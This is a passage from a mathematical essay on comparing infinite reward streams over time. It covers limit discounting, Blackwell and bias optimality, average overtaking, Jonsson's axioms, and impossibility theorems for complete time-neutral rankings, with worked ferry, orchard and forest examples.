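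In the proof, let sₜ be the sum of x's first t rewards minus the sum of y's, and let s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, …). This difference changes by xₜ − yₜ at step t, so subtracting the delayed stream (0, s) = (0, s₁, s₂, …) from s gives x − y. By additivity, x is at least as good as y exactly when s is at least as good as (0, s).

Now suppose the leads are bounded and have an average s̄. By the compensation principle, s is as good as (s̄,s), so we can compare (s̄,s) with (0,s) instead. These two streams differ only at the first step. By the Pareto principle, x is therefore at least as good as y exactly when s̄ is at least zero.

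The last step uses a theorem that Georg Frobenius proved in 1880. If the average of the running totals converges, the discounted sum tends to the same number as γ approaches 1. The survival reading of discounting makes this plausible, because the discounted lead is then the expected lead in running totals when the rewards stop. As γ approaches 1, the stopping time spreads over ever longer stretches, so the expectation approaches a plain average.

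If one stream has the higher average reward, its lead in total reward grows without limit, so the lead has no average. The proof handles this case by lowering that stream's rewards after some late step until the two streams' averages match. For example, replacing the constant stream's rewards with zeros after step 200 leaves a total of 200, which still beats the front-loaded stream's 100. The full constant stream is better than this reduced version by the Pareto principle, so it is also better than the front-loaded stream.

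Time neutrality follows from the three axioms. For example, when (1,0,0,…) is compared with (0,1,0,…), the leads are 1, 0, 0, …, which average 0, so the streams tie. Geometric discounting satisfies the Pareto principle and additivity, so only the compensation principle excludes it. The long-run average satisfies additivity and the compensation principle, since the payment does not change the average, but it violates the Pareto principle.

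### The ferry owner's choice

Overtaking could not rank the ferry owner's two options, starting now (2,0,2,0,…) and waiting (c,2,0,2,0,…), when c was between 0 and 2. The total reward so far from starting now, minus the total from waiting, alternates between 2 − c and −c, so the difference averages 1 − c. The owner should start now if c is below 1 and wait if c is above 1, and at c = 1 the options tie.

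This also removes the loss that came from treating unranked options as equally acceptable. The owner switched from waiting for 1.5 to starting now, and then to waiting for 0.5. Under this method, each switch is to a stream that is worse by 0.5.

If γ is read as a survival probability, the ferry stops for good after each day with probability 1−γ, so it runs for an odd number of days with probability 1/(1+γ). This is 52.6 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 50.03 per cent at γ = 0.999. In the limit, the answer therefore assumes that odd and even lifetimes are equally likely. Ord would need the same weighting to get this answer from his infinite numbers. An owner who knows that the ferry will stop after a return trip should instead wait for any positive payment. The tie at c = 1 is therefore reasonable for someone who has no idea when the ferry will stop, but not for everyone who expects it to run for a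 long time.

### Policies that stay best as γ rises

Treating the undiscounted case as a limit is a much older idea in the study of decision processes. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) considered a system with finitely many states and actions. Ronald Howard had already solved the discounted problem, but the undiscounted one was substantially harder, and Blackwell approached it through discount factors γ just below 1. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) summarises his central result as showing that some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state for all γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal.

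The result holds because a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. The discounted value of each one is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely many times, so the best policy stops changing once γ passes the last crossing. In the orchard without storms, felling is worth 100 and always harvesting is worth 1/(1−γ). Always harvesting is worth more for every γ above 0.99, so it is Blackwell optimal.

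The argument fails if the values are not such simple functions of γ. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies robust decision processes, in which the agent knows only a range of possible transition probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. In one of its examples, the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so the best action keeps changing and no policy is Blackwell optimal.

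*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) describes Blackwell optimality as perhaps the most selective criterion for these problems. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the long-run average, but many policies that do so are not Blackwell optimal.

1-optimality, a slightly weaker standard than Blackwell optimality, applies the limit-discounted criterion to policies. A 1-optimal policy may fall short of the best discounted value at every γ below 1, as long as the shortfall tends to zero as γ approaches 1. In the orchard with a 1 per cent storm risk, always harvesting has a discounted value of 1/(1−0.99γ), which is 50.3 at γ = 0.99, 91.0 at 0.999 and 99.0 at 0.9999. Felling at once is worth 100 at every γ. Both policies are therefore 1-optimal, but only felling at once is Blackwell optimal. Leaving all the fruit on the trees is worth 0, so it is not 1-optimal,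 although its long-run average reward is no lower than that of the other two policies.

The same thing happens to the ferry owner when c is 1. The discounted lead of starting now is (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is positive at every γ below 1 but tends to zero as γ approaches 1. Blackwell optimality therefore requires the owner to start now, while 1-optimality permits either choice. Blackwell optimality retains a slight preference for earlier rewards, ranking (100,0,0,…) above (0,100,0,…) because the earlier payment is worth more at every γ below 1. 1-optimality is the better criterion for someone who wants strict time neutrality.

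### Average first, then what is left over

For a stationary policy in a finite problem, the discounted value when γ is close to 1 is approximately

g/(1−γ) + b,

where g is the long-run average and b is a fixed number called the bias. The error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. For (2,0,2,0,…), for instance, the discounted sum is 2/(1−γ²), which equals 1/(1−γ) + 1/(1+γ). So the average is 1 and the bias is 1/2.

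| Stream | Average g | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0,2,0,…) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (c,2,0,2,0,…) | 1 | c − 1/2 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1,1,…) | 1 | −1 |
| Alternating | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (0,1,0,1,…) | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Front-loaded | 0 | 100 |

As γ approaches 1, any difference in the first term outgrows the difference in bias, so the stream with the higher average ranks higher. If the averages are equal, the first terms cancel and the stream with the higher bias ranks higher. This is why 1-optimality is also called bias optimality. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* splits the search for a bias-optimal policy into three simpler decision problems, each solvable by standard methods.

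The criterion compares streams instead of giving each one a number because, by the same formula, the value of a single stream has a finite limit only if g is zero. Xu (2026), in *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?*, proves that the values of a fixed policy in a finite problem all have finite limits exactly when the long-run average is zero from every state. For example, the stream (1,−1,1,−1,…) has a long-run average of zero, and its value tends to 1/2 even though its running totals never converge.

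Where these limit values exist, the value of (c,x) is c plus the value of x. This rule makes planning practical, because an agent can evaluate an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. Under the rule, the constant stream (1,1,1,…) can't have a finite value, since no finite V satisfies V = 1 + V. Xu contrasts this with Ramanujan summation, another way of giving values to series that don't converge. In the version he studies, (0,0,0,…) has a value but (1,0,0,…) has none, so an agent could not compare a reward of 1 now with a reward of 0 now when no reward follows either.

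### Averaging the running totals

Arthur Veinott proposed a related criterion in 1966, average overtaking, which uses no discount factor. It takes the first stream's lead over the second in running total at each step and averages these leads over the first T steps. The first stream is at least as good as the second if the lower limit of this average, as T grows, is at least zero. For the ferry owner, the average again tends to 1 − c.

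Average overtaking differs from ranking by long-run average reward. If one stream gains an extra 100 at the first step and is otherwise identical to another, its total reward is 100 ahead at every step from then on. The mean of those leads is 100, so average overtaking counts the gain in full, but the gain does not change the long-run average.

Veinott conjectured that every finite problem has an optimal stationary policy under his criterion. Denardo and Miller (1968) proved this in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*. Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, showed that in finite problems a policy is optimal under average overtaking if and only if it is 1-optimal.

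Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, showed that the equivalence fails when there are infinitely many states, even if they are countable. A policy that is optimal under either criterion may then also fail to maximise the long-run average. According to Jonsson, every policy that is optimal under average overtaking is also 1-optimal, but the converse does not hold in general.

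Some infinite problems have no policy that is close to optimal for every γ near 1. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2002) cites an example by Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin in which nothing is random and the agent always has finitely many actions. The best discounted value per step tends to one number as γ approaches 1, the best average over n steps tends to another as n grows, and the best long-run average differs from both.

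### Jonsson's theorem

Average overtaking and 1-optimality always yield an optimal policy in a finite problem, but overtaking sometimes yields none. Jonsson asked whether another reasonable criterion might also always yield an optimal policy but select different policies. He required a ranking to satisfy five axioms: the Pareto principle, time neutrality, stationarity, additivity and the weak version of Brock's axiom.

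His theorem is that if such a ranking makes a policy optimal among stationary policies, average overtaking does too. "Optimal" here means at least as good as every alternative from every starting state. For the ferry owner with c = 1.5, no ranking that meets the five axioms can make starting now optimal. Overtaking meets all five, and it is consistent with the theorem because it makes neither choice optimal.

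The proof compares the optimal policy's stream x with any other stationary policy's stream y. If their averages differ, every ranking that satisfies the five axioms ranks the stream with the higher average above the other, so x must have the higher average. If the averages are equal, x's lead in running totals is a repeating pattern plus a part that converges. As in the characterisation theorem, x is at least as good as y only if the stream of leads is at least as good as the same stream delayed by one step, with a zero in front. The delay argument then shows that the average lead can't be negative, which is all that average overtaking requires.

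The theorem holds in only one direction, since a ranking can satisfy the axioms and still make no policy optimal. To get full agreement with average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies produce, Jonsson adds two conditions. The ranking must compare every pair of those streams, and it must be continuous, which means that if every increase in a stream's first reward, however small, would make it better than another stream, then it is at least as good as that stream without the increase. He admits that he chose these conditions because the proof needed them, not for ethical or economic reasons. He also gives an alternative that uses only the Pareto principle, additivity and the compensation principle. Either set of axioms guarantees an optimal policy among the stationary ones.

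Someone who accepts the five axioms and wants an answer in every finite problem therefore has little freedom. The theorem's weak point is that it covers only stationary policies. Jonsson could not determine whether it still holds in finite problems when a policy may depend on the date.

### Unranked pairs and unwanted ties

Limit discounting can't rank every pair of bounded streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld give an example based on factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on). Their stream a gives a reward of 0 from each factorial step until just before the step number doubles, and 1 at every other step. The zeros are therefore at steps 1, 2–3, 6–11, 24–47 and so on.

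By the end of each long gap, the mean reward has fallen to about 1/2. Before the next gap starts, it has climbed back almost to 1. Discounting smooths these swings, because its weights decline gradually instead of stopping at a cut-off. The cost of delaying the stream by one step, (1−γ)V, still swings between 3/4 and 1 as γ approaches 1. So if the payment for the delay is r, the verdicts are as follows:

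| Payment r | Limit discounting | Average overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Don't delay | Don't delay |
| 0.6 | Don't delay | Unranked |
| 0.9 | Unranked | Unranked |
| Above 1 | Delay | Delay |

Limit discounting ranks more pairs here than average overtaking does, and the difference can be large. For the earlier stream of ones and zeros in runs of doubling length, average overtaking doesn't determine whether a reward between 1/3 and 2/3 makes up for a delay, while limit discounting leaves this open only for rewards between about 0.497 and 0.503.

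Besides leaving some pairs unranked, limit discounting turns some of overtaking's strict preferences into ties. A stream with reward 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and 0 elsewhere is better than its delayed copy under both overtaking and catching-up. But its long-run average is 0, so under limit discounting the two streams tie by the compensation principle. Limit discounting never reverses a ranking made by overtaking or catching-up, because whenever either makes one stream at least as good as another, limit discounting does too. Whether the lost preference matters depends on how much weight one gives to a lead in total reward that appears ever more rarely.

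The main theorems also assume bounded rewards. If the differences between two streams are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, the discounted lead is undefined for any γ above 1/2, so it has no limit as γ approaches 1. Jonsson extends part of his theory to unbounded streams using average overtaking and a version of the compensation principle. In this version, a reward equal to the upper limit of the mean rewards, if that limit is finite, is enough to make up for a delay.

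Finally, Jonsson's theory compares only expected rewards, so it cannot account for an agent's attitude to risk. Under the Pareto principle, an agent must prefer an even chance of a reward of 1 or 4, which averages 2.5, to a guaranteed reward of 2. Jonsson says this is inappropriate for risk-averse agents.

### The claim about infinite ethics

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* presents an early version of Jonsson's work as the first legitimate ethical system for comparing endless streams of welfare. It argues that earlier criteria left obvious pairs of streams unranked and gave no reason to think a decision-maker would never face them. Limit discounting can compare any two streams that stationary policies produce in a finite decision process. The essay suggests that these may be the only streams that matter in practice, since a person's brain has finitely many neurons and so can perhaps be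 in only finitely many states over any period.

The mathematical part of the claim is correct. In a finite problem, the difference in discounted value between two stationary policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so it must tend to a number or to plus or minus infinity as γ approaches 1. The claim to be first is harder to defend, because Blackwell, Veinott and Lippman had established the main results about optimal policies by 1969. Jonsson added a set of axioms that leads to these results.

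The practical part requires the whole world, not just the agent's brain, to have finitely many possible states, because rewards depend on both. A world that can grow or keep an ever longer record of its past has infinitely many states. If the world is finite, the claim is fairly strong, because it covers any agent with bounded memory. Such an agent's policy counts as stationary once we include its memory in the state. But in a finite world, rewards are bounded and expected rewards settle into a repeating pattern, so the assumption rules out endless growth.

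Another worry in the essay is that payoffs may change. For example, people might discover that insects are more conscious than they had thought, and revise how good some states are. A finite model can include such revisions only if it lists the possible discoveries in advance.

The author hoped that someone would prove that limit discounting, or something like it, can compare any two streams that a computer program can generate. Limit discounting itself can't, because short programs can print both the factorial stream a and the stream (0.9,a), which limit discounting doesn't rank.

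In the comments, a reader reports a proof that no algorithm can rank all streams of whole numbers while respecting the Pareto principle. An algorithm that reads the streams one reward at a time fails because it must declare two identical streams tied after reading finitely many rewards, and it would declare the same tie if one stream were better at a step it hadn't read. The problem applies equally to a discounted sum with a fixed γ, so it is not specific to limit discounting.

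Another comment points out a more serious restriction, which is that limit discounting depends on the order of the rewards. Rearranging (1,0,1,0,…) can produce (1,0,0,1,0,0,…), which contains the same rewards but has an average of 1/3 instead of 1/2. This causes no trouble for rewards over time, whose order is given. But if the numbers are the welfare of infinitely many people who all live at once, they have no given order, and limit discounting can rank the same two populations differently depending on how one lists the people.

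## Properties that no complete ranking can combine

Limit discounting and overtaking both satisfy the Pareto principle and time neutrality, but both leave some pairs of streams unranked. A series of theorems, each assuming less than the one before, shows that a complete ranking with both properties exists but that nobody can describe one explicitly.

### No continuous ranking

Peter Diamond published the first result in 1965 and credited it to Menahem Yaari. If rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no complete ranking can be continuous, be time neutral and satisfy the Pareto principle all at once. A ranking is continuous here if small enough changes to two streams never reverse a strict ranking between them. The size of a change is the largest difference it makes at any single step, so (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, …) is within 0.01 of a stream of zeros, although its running total grows without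 limit.

Continuity matters because it lets us give each stream a score. We can compare any stream x with constant streams, raising the constant c from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, the constant stream of 0s is no better than x and the constant stream of 1s is no worse. A continuous ranking can't jump from below x to above it, so for some c the constant stream is exactly as good as x. The Pareto principle allows only one such c, which can serve as the score of x. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no ranking with the other properties in Diamond's theorem can be represented by scores, continuous or not. Diamond's theorem follows from this stronger result.

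Lauwers points out that continuity is a technical condition and easy to manipulate. Every ranking becomes continuous if we set the distance between any two different streams to 1. Weakening the Pareto principle does less to remove the conflict. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel showed in 2003 that Diamond's result still holds under the weak Pareto principle, which requires a stream to rank higher only if it is better at every step.

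### No numerical score

A score gives each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams and the same number for equally good ones. The discounted sum is a score. Basu and Mitra proved that no score satisfies both the Pareto principle and time neutrality, even if every reward is 0 or 1.

For the proof, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, …. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives 1 at step n if the nth fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(p) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1.

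| p | x(p) | x⁺(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0,0,0,1,0,1,0,…) | (1,0,0,1,0,1,0,…) |
| 0.45 | (0,1,0,1,0,1,1,…) | (1,1,0,1,0,1,1,…) |

By the Pareto principle, x⁺(p) is better than x(p), so there is a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of p can't overlap. For example, swapping steps 1 and 2 of x⁺(0.3) gives (0,1,0,1,0,1,0,…), which is equally good by time neutrality. This stream is never higher than x(0.45), and is lower at step 7 and infinitely many later steps, because infinitely many fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.45. So x(0.45) is better than x⁺(0.3), and the whole gap for 0.45 lies above the gap for 0.3. The same argument works for any other two values of p, with at most one swap.

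The score would therefore need a separate gap on the number line for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap would contain a fraction that is in no other gap. But there are too few fractions for this, because an infinite list can include all the fractions but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

The same streams show that no score can represent overtaking, because overtaking ranks them in the same way. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that no score preserves overtaking. In a later version, they derived the impossibility from a Pareto condition that can ignore gains at finitely many steps.

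A ranking can be complete even if no score represents it. Suppose we rank pairs of real numbers by the first number and use the second only to break ties. We can compare any two pairs, but a score would need a separate gap for each value of the first number, and again there are too many gaps to fit on the number line. Basu and Mitra's theorem excludes only scores that are real numbers, so it doesn't exclude a complete ranking or the infinite numbers that Ord gives to streams.

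### A complete ranking exists

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies both the Pareto principle and time neutrality. Zame (2007) sketches the argument in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* The argument starts from the Suppes-Sen principle, which ranks two streams only when the two properties imply a ranking, and extends it to a complete ranking.

If two streams x and y are still unranked, we can declare x better. To keep the ranking transitive, we must also put every stream that is at least as good as x above every stream that is no better than y. This could only contradict an earlier comparison if y were already ranked at least as good as x. If we continue until no unranked pair is left, the ranking is complete. It still satisfies the Pareto principle and time neutrality, because the starting ranking already contained every comparison they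 require.

There are too many pairs to work through one at a time, and we have no rule for which stream in each pair to put first. Svensson's proof therefore needs the axiom of choice, which is also used to construct the hyperreal numbers. This axiom permits infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. It guarantees that certain objects exist without giving any way to identify one.

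### Why nobody can write it down

Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that Svensson could not have avoided the axiom of choice. Zame and Lauwers independently proved this, Lauwers in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (2010).

Zame's proof uses probability. Suppose we draw two streams x and y at random, with each reward equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A ranking is measurable if the event "x is at least as good as y" has a well-defined probability. Zame shows that no complete ranking with the two properties is measurable, even if we require only the weak version of the Pareto principle.

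Suppose a complete ranking is measurable, and swapping finitely many rewards within a stream never affects which stream is better. We draw every reward in two streams, x and y, independently from the same distribution. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, an event that such swaps never affect has probability 0 or 1. This applies to both "x is better than y" and "y is better than x". The two events are equally likely because we drew x and y in the same way, and they can't both have probability 1. Both therefore have probability 0, so x and y tie with probability 1.

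Some stream x\* must then tie with almost every other stream. A random stream has a probability of about 0.58 of having a first reward of at most 3/4, a second of at most 7/8, a third of at most 15/16, and so on. Almost all the streams within these limits tie with x\*. Suppose each of those that tie is raised by adding 1/8 to its first reward, 1/16 to its second, 1/32 to its third, and so on. Each raised stream is better at every step than the original, so it ranks above x\*. The raised streams also have a total probability of about 0.58. No stream can both tie with x\* and rank above it, so the two groups don't overlap and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But they add up to about 1.16, which is a contradiction.

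In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the usual axioms, along with a weak form of the axiom of choice that permits an endless sequence of choices made one after another. No complete ranking in the model has both properties, so nobody can prove from these axioms that such a ranking exists. Zame notes that these axioms are enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis. He also shows that, in a precise sense, nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly.

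Lauwers uses even weaker assumptions. Rewards can be limited to 0 and 1, and the Pareto principle need only apply when one stream is better at infinitely many steps. He shows that a complete, time-neutral ranking that meets these assumptions would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Most collections that anyone can describe lack this property, and proving that a non-Ramsey set exists requires the axiom of choice.

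Svensson's theorem is therefore of little help to a planner. The ferry owner can declare that waiting for 0.5 is better than starting now, and some complete ranking will be consistent with that. But the owner can't state a rule that settles every such choice and keeps both properties. In his survey, Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof contributes almost nothing to the question of how to order streams.

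### Rankings that compare almost every pair

Zame also claimed that in almost all pairs of streams, every time-neutral ranking, measurable or not, puts neither stream ahead. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that this is false. They group together streams that differ only by finitely many swaps, then use the axiom of choice to put all the groups in a single order without ties, so two streams tie only if they belong to the same group. There are only countably many ways to rearrange finitely many steps, so a random pair has zero probability of tying. The ranking therefore strictly ranks almost every pair while satisfying the Pareto principle and time neutrality.

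Zame showed correctly that the set of pairs in which x is better contains no measurable part with positive probability, and that the same is true of the set in which y is better. He then wrongly concluded that their union contains no such part either. This need not follow if the sets are not measurable, and in Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking the union contains almost every pair. The error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, because their proofs assume that the ranking is measurable and derive a contradiction.

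Zame's claim is still a good guide for criteria that people can state. The zero–one argument applies to any measurable time-neutral ranking, complete or not. Under overtaking, for instance, the lead of one random stream over another keeps changing sign, so neither stays ahead. The new result shows that time neutrality and the Pareto principle don't by themselves force a ranking to be indecisive, but it doesn't help anyone choose, because the extra comparisons come from an order that nobody can specify.

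### Ties that take infinitely many swaps

The theorems so far use time neutrality only for finitely many swaps. Turning (1,0,1,0,…) into (0,1,0,1,…) takes infinitely many. As we saw when comparing running totals, stationarity and the Pareto principle rule out a tie between these two streams, even if the ranking is incomplete. If they were tied, putting a 0 in front of both would tie (0,1,0,1,…) with (0,0,1,0,…). Then (1,0,1,0,…) would be only as good as (0,0,1,0,…), even though its first reward is larger and the rest are the same.

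Overtaking and limit discounting satisfy the Pareto principle and stationarity, but they don't rank (1,0,1,0,…) and (0,1,0,1,…) as tied. The long-run average keeps the tie and stationarity but violates the Pareto principle. The remaining option is to give up stationarity, which Lauwers illustrates with a modified version of overtaking. Under this rule, one stream is at least as good as another if, for some number k, its running total is at least as high at every late enough multiple of k. With k = 2, the two streams' running totals are equal at every multiple, so the streams tie. The rule still satisfies the Pareto principle, and it ranks more pairs than overtaking does.

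Some of the rule's new verdicts are hard to defend. In the ferry example, it requires the owner to wait for any payment, however small, as if the ferry were certain to stop after a return trip.

Treating all rearrangements as equally good is impossible even without stationarity. Fleurbaey and Michel give a stream whose odd-numbered rewards fall towards 0 while its even-numbered rewards rise towards 2:

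(1, 3/2, 1/3, 7/4, 1/5, 11/6, …)

Moving each reward to a neighbouring place in the sequence that runs from the falling rewards to the rising ones gives

(3/2, 7/4, 1, 11/6, 1/3, 15/8, …).

The second stream contains the same rewards, each used once, but is better at every step, so the two streams cannot tie under any ranking that satisfies even the weak Pareto principle.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

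An explicit ranking must lack at least one of completeness, the Pareto principle and time neutrality. Lauwers favours starting from an incomplete ranking. He sees its gaps as the result of taking an unbiased position, which leaves room for other considerations to decide.

How many pairs an incomplete ranking leaves unranked depends on which streams a decision-maker has to compare. For streams of independent random rewards, it is almost every pair, as we have just seen. But limit discounting ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies produce in a finite Markov decision process. The impossibility theorems don't apply there because they are about rankings of all streams, or at least of all streams of 0s and 1s. Someone whose problem is finite can therefore have completeness, the Pareto principle and time neutrality together. In problems that can produce more irregular streams, an agent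 will need a second rule for choosing when the criterion doesn't rank the options.

### Weakening the Pareto principle

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the Pareto principle to fewer pairs of streams. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) fills a gap in earlier results on this approach. In the table, the first stream is never worse than the second, and there are at least two possible rewards. Each row shows in which periods the first stream must be better before a time-neutral score has to rank it higher.

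| Better at | When does a time-neutral score exist? |
|---|---|
| At least one step | Never |
| Steps whose share of the first T steps keeps returning above some positive level | Never |
| Steps whose share eventually stays above some positive level | If there are finitely many possible rewards |
| Steps whose share tends to 1 | Only if there are finitely many possible rewards |
| All but finitely many steps | Only if the possible rewards contain no copy of the integers |
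| Every step | Only if the possible rewards contain no copy of the integers |

The lower limit of the mean rewards works as a score for the third row. When only finitely many rewards are possible, every improvement is at least some fixed amount. If improvements make up at least a tenth of the steps from some point on, they raise the lower limit by at least a tenth of that amount. The same score fails in the second row because the lower limit may not rise at all when the improved steps come in runs whose lengths grow ever faster, separated by gaps that grow just as fast.

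Dubey and Laguzzi's own result is the fifth row. A copy of the integers is a set of rewards ordered like the integers, with no smallest or largest member, such as …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. The numbers between 0 and 1 contain such a set, but the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on do not, because any collection of them has a smallest member.

For whole-number rewards, they construct a score explicitly. The score represents a ranking that first compares how often the lowest reward occurs in each stream, with fewer occurrences being better. If the counts are equal, the ranking compares the counts of the second-lowest reward, and so on. If some reward occurs infinitely often in both streams and all the lower counts are equal, the streams tie. Rankings like this often can't be represented by a score, but here the counts are whole numbers, and a countable list of benchmarks can separate any two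 streams that differ in rank. A stream gets 1/2 for being at least as good as the first benchmark, another 1/4 for the second, another 1/8 for the third, and so on.

This score is stationary, and no rearrangement of the steps changes it. It satisfies the weakened Pareto principle by depending almost entirely on the worst steps, so it penalizes low rewards severely. The growing stream ranks first among the test streams because it has no 0s and only one 1, and the constant stream ranks second. The alternating and front-loaded streams both contain infinitely many 0s, so they tie with each other and with a stream of zeros. The constant stream also beats (0,100,100,100,…), because a single 0 outweighs infinitely many rewards of 100.

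If the possible rewards do contain a copy of the integers, the weaker condition doesn't help. Dubey and Laguzzi show that no score exists in that case, and that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking, even one that no score represents. Someone who allows every reward between 0 and 1 must therefore weaken the Pareto principle further, for example by applying it only when one stream is better at every step by at least some fixed amount. The lower limit of the mean rewards meets that condition, but it can stay the same when the gains shrink towards zero.

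Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim took a related approach in 2012. They sort a stream's rewards from worst to best and discount by position in the sorted list rather than by date. This gives the growing stream the same value as ordinary discounting, and rearranging its steps doesn't change that value. For streams that never settle, their rule uses the lower limit of the rewards and counts only the rewards below it. Lauwers notes that the rule makes (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) tie with a stream of zeros, which violates even the weak Pareto principle.

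### Giving up time neutrality

Without time neutrality, explicit and complete rankings are easy to find. Discounting is the most familiar, and Koopmans's axioms single it out. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives a more extreme example for sets of rewards in which every collection has a smallest member. This ranking compares two streams at the first step where exactly one of them gives the lowest possible reward, and ranks the other stream higher. If there is no such step, it moves on to the next-lowest reward.

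When rewards are 0 or 1, the ranking orders two streams by the first step at which they differ, so (1,0,0,0,…) beats (0,1,1,1,…). Discounting gives the same order whenever γ is below 1/2, because one early reward then outweighs all later ones combined. The ranking also favours transfers from a better-off step to a worse-off one, provided the worse-off step stays the lower of the two. With more than three possible rewards, no score can combine the Pareto principle with even a weak preference for such transfers. The ranking therefore has no score in that case, even though it can be written down explicitly.

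A discounter also has to choose a rate, and small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. Lauwers reports calculations by Fleurbaey and Zuber of the return that would justify giving up one dollar today. If the return comes in 200 years, it must be about 16 dollars at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, but 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

Raising the discount factor γ towards 1 doesn't always change the eventual outcome. In one of Lauwers's examples, successive generations use a forest. They can cut it at a sustainable rate, which gives each generation 0.25 for ever, or they can live on 0.1 for n steps while the forest expands slightly, cut it at full capacity for another n steps at 1 each, and get nothing afterwards. If we multiply the discounted sum by 1−γ, the sustainable plan is worth 0.25 and the best destructive plan about 0.30. The best destructive plan has γⁿ close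 to 0.45, so n is about 80 at γ = 0.99 and about 800 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore delays the forest's destruction from about step 160 to about step 1,600, but doesn't prevent it.

### Adding a term for the far future

Graciela Chichilnisky tried to prevent such outcomes in 1996 without ignoring the present. She ruled out two extremes. Under dictatorship of the present, whenever one stream is better than another, changes after some late enough date can never reverse the ranking, as with discounting when rewards are bounded. Under dictatorship of the future, changes before a late enough date can never reverse the ranking, as with the long-run average. According to Lauwers, she showed that a complete, continuous ranking that avoids both extremes and meets an independence condition like Koopmans's must have a score of the form

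λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + … + φ(r),

where the positive weights λ have a finite sum and φ depends only on the far future.

For example, we can score each stream by the mean of its long-run average and 1−γ times its discounted sum. The sustainable forest plan then scores 0.25 and the destructive one about 0.15. At γ = 0.9, an endless stream of 1s scores at least 1/2 however long it is delayed, while a single 1 today scores 0.05. Under discounting alone, the single reward scores higher once the stream is delayed by 22 steps or more.

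This score is not time neutral, because its discounted part gives early rewards more weight. It also violates stationarity. At γ = 0.9 the front-loaded stream scores 5 and the constant stream 1. Putting zeros in front of both shrinks the discounted part but does not change the average. With 20 zeros the front-loaded stream still scores higher (0.61 against 0.56), but with 21 it scores lower (0.547 against 0.555). An agent that reapplies the score at each date can therefore reverse its own plans.

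The term φ is also a problem because some bounded streams have no long-run average. Lauwers showed that nobody can explicitly describe a term that covers all bounded streams and satisfies Chichilnisky's conditions. One can restrict the score to streams whose far future settles down, or replace φ with the lower limit of the rewards. But the lower limit isn't additive, since it is 0 for both (1,0,1,0,…) and (0,1,0,1,…) and 1 for their sum.

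### Why the best plan can disappear

Under a mixed score, there may be no best plan. Suppose an orchard yields a reward of 1 per step, and its owner can replant it once, at any time. After replanting, it yields nothing for 20 steps and then 2 per step forever. The table gives the mixed score with γ = 0.9 and equal weights on the two parts.

| Plan | Discounted part | Long-run average | Mixed score |
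|---|---|---|---|
| Replant now | 0.243 | 2 | 1.122 |
| Replant after 10 steps | 0.736 | 2 | 1.368 |
| Replant after 50 steps | 0.996 | 2 | 1.498 |
| Never replant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Waiting longer always improves the discounted part by pushing the 20 empty steps further away, and any finite wait leaves the average at 2. Replanting one step later is therefore always better, and the score approaches 1.5 without reaching it. An owner who keeps waiting never replants and ends up with 1, less than any plan that involves replanting. Neither part causes this problem alone, because never replanting is best under discounting and every replanting date is equally good under the average. Under limit discounting, the owner should replant at once, because each step of delay gains 1 but gives up 2.

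As the replanting date moves later, the plans agree with "never replant" for more and more steps, but their scores approach 1.5, while never replanting scores only 1. We could exclude such jumps by requiring a different kind of continuity, called continuity in the product topology, under which two streams are close if their rewards are close at every step up to some late date. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) study it in *Future-blindness and the product topology*. This continuity guarantees a best plan in a wide range of problems, including ones with infinitely many options.

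If a ranking of all bounded streams is continuous in this sense and puts x above y, there is a date such that no improvement to y's rewards after that date, however large, can reverse their order. Such a ranking is called eventually blind. Among a broad class of definitions of closeness, this one is the least restrictive that makes every continuous ranking eventually blind.

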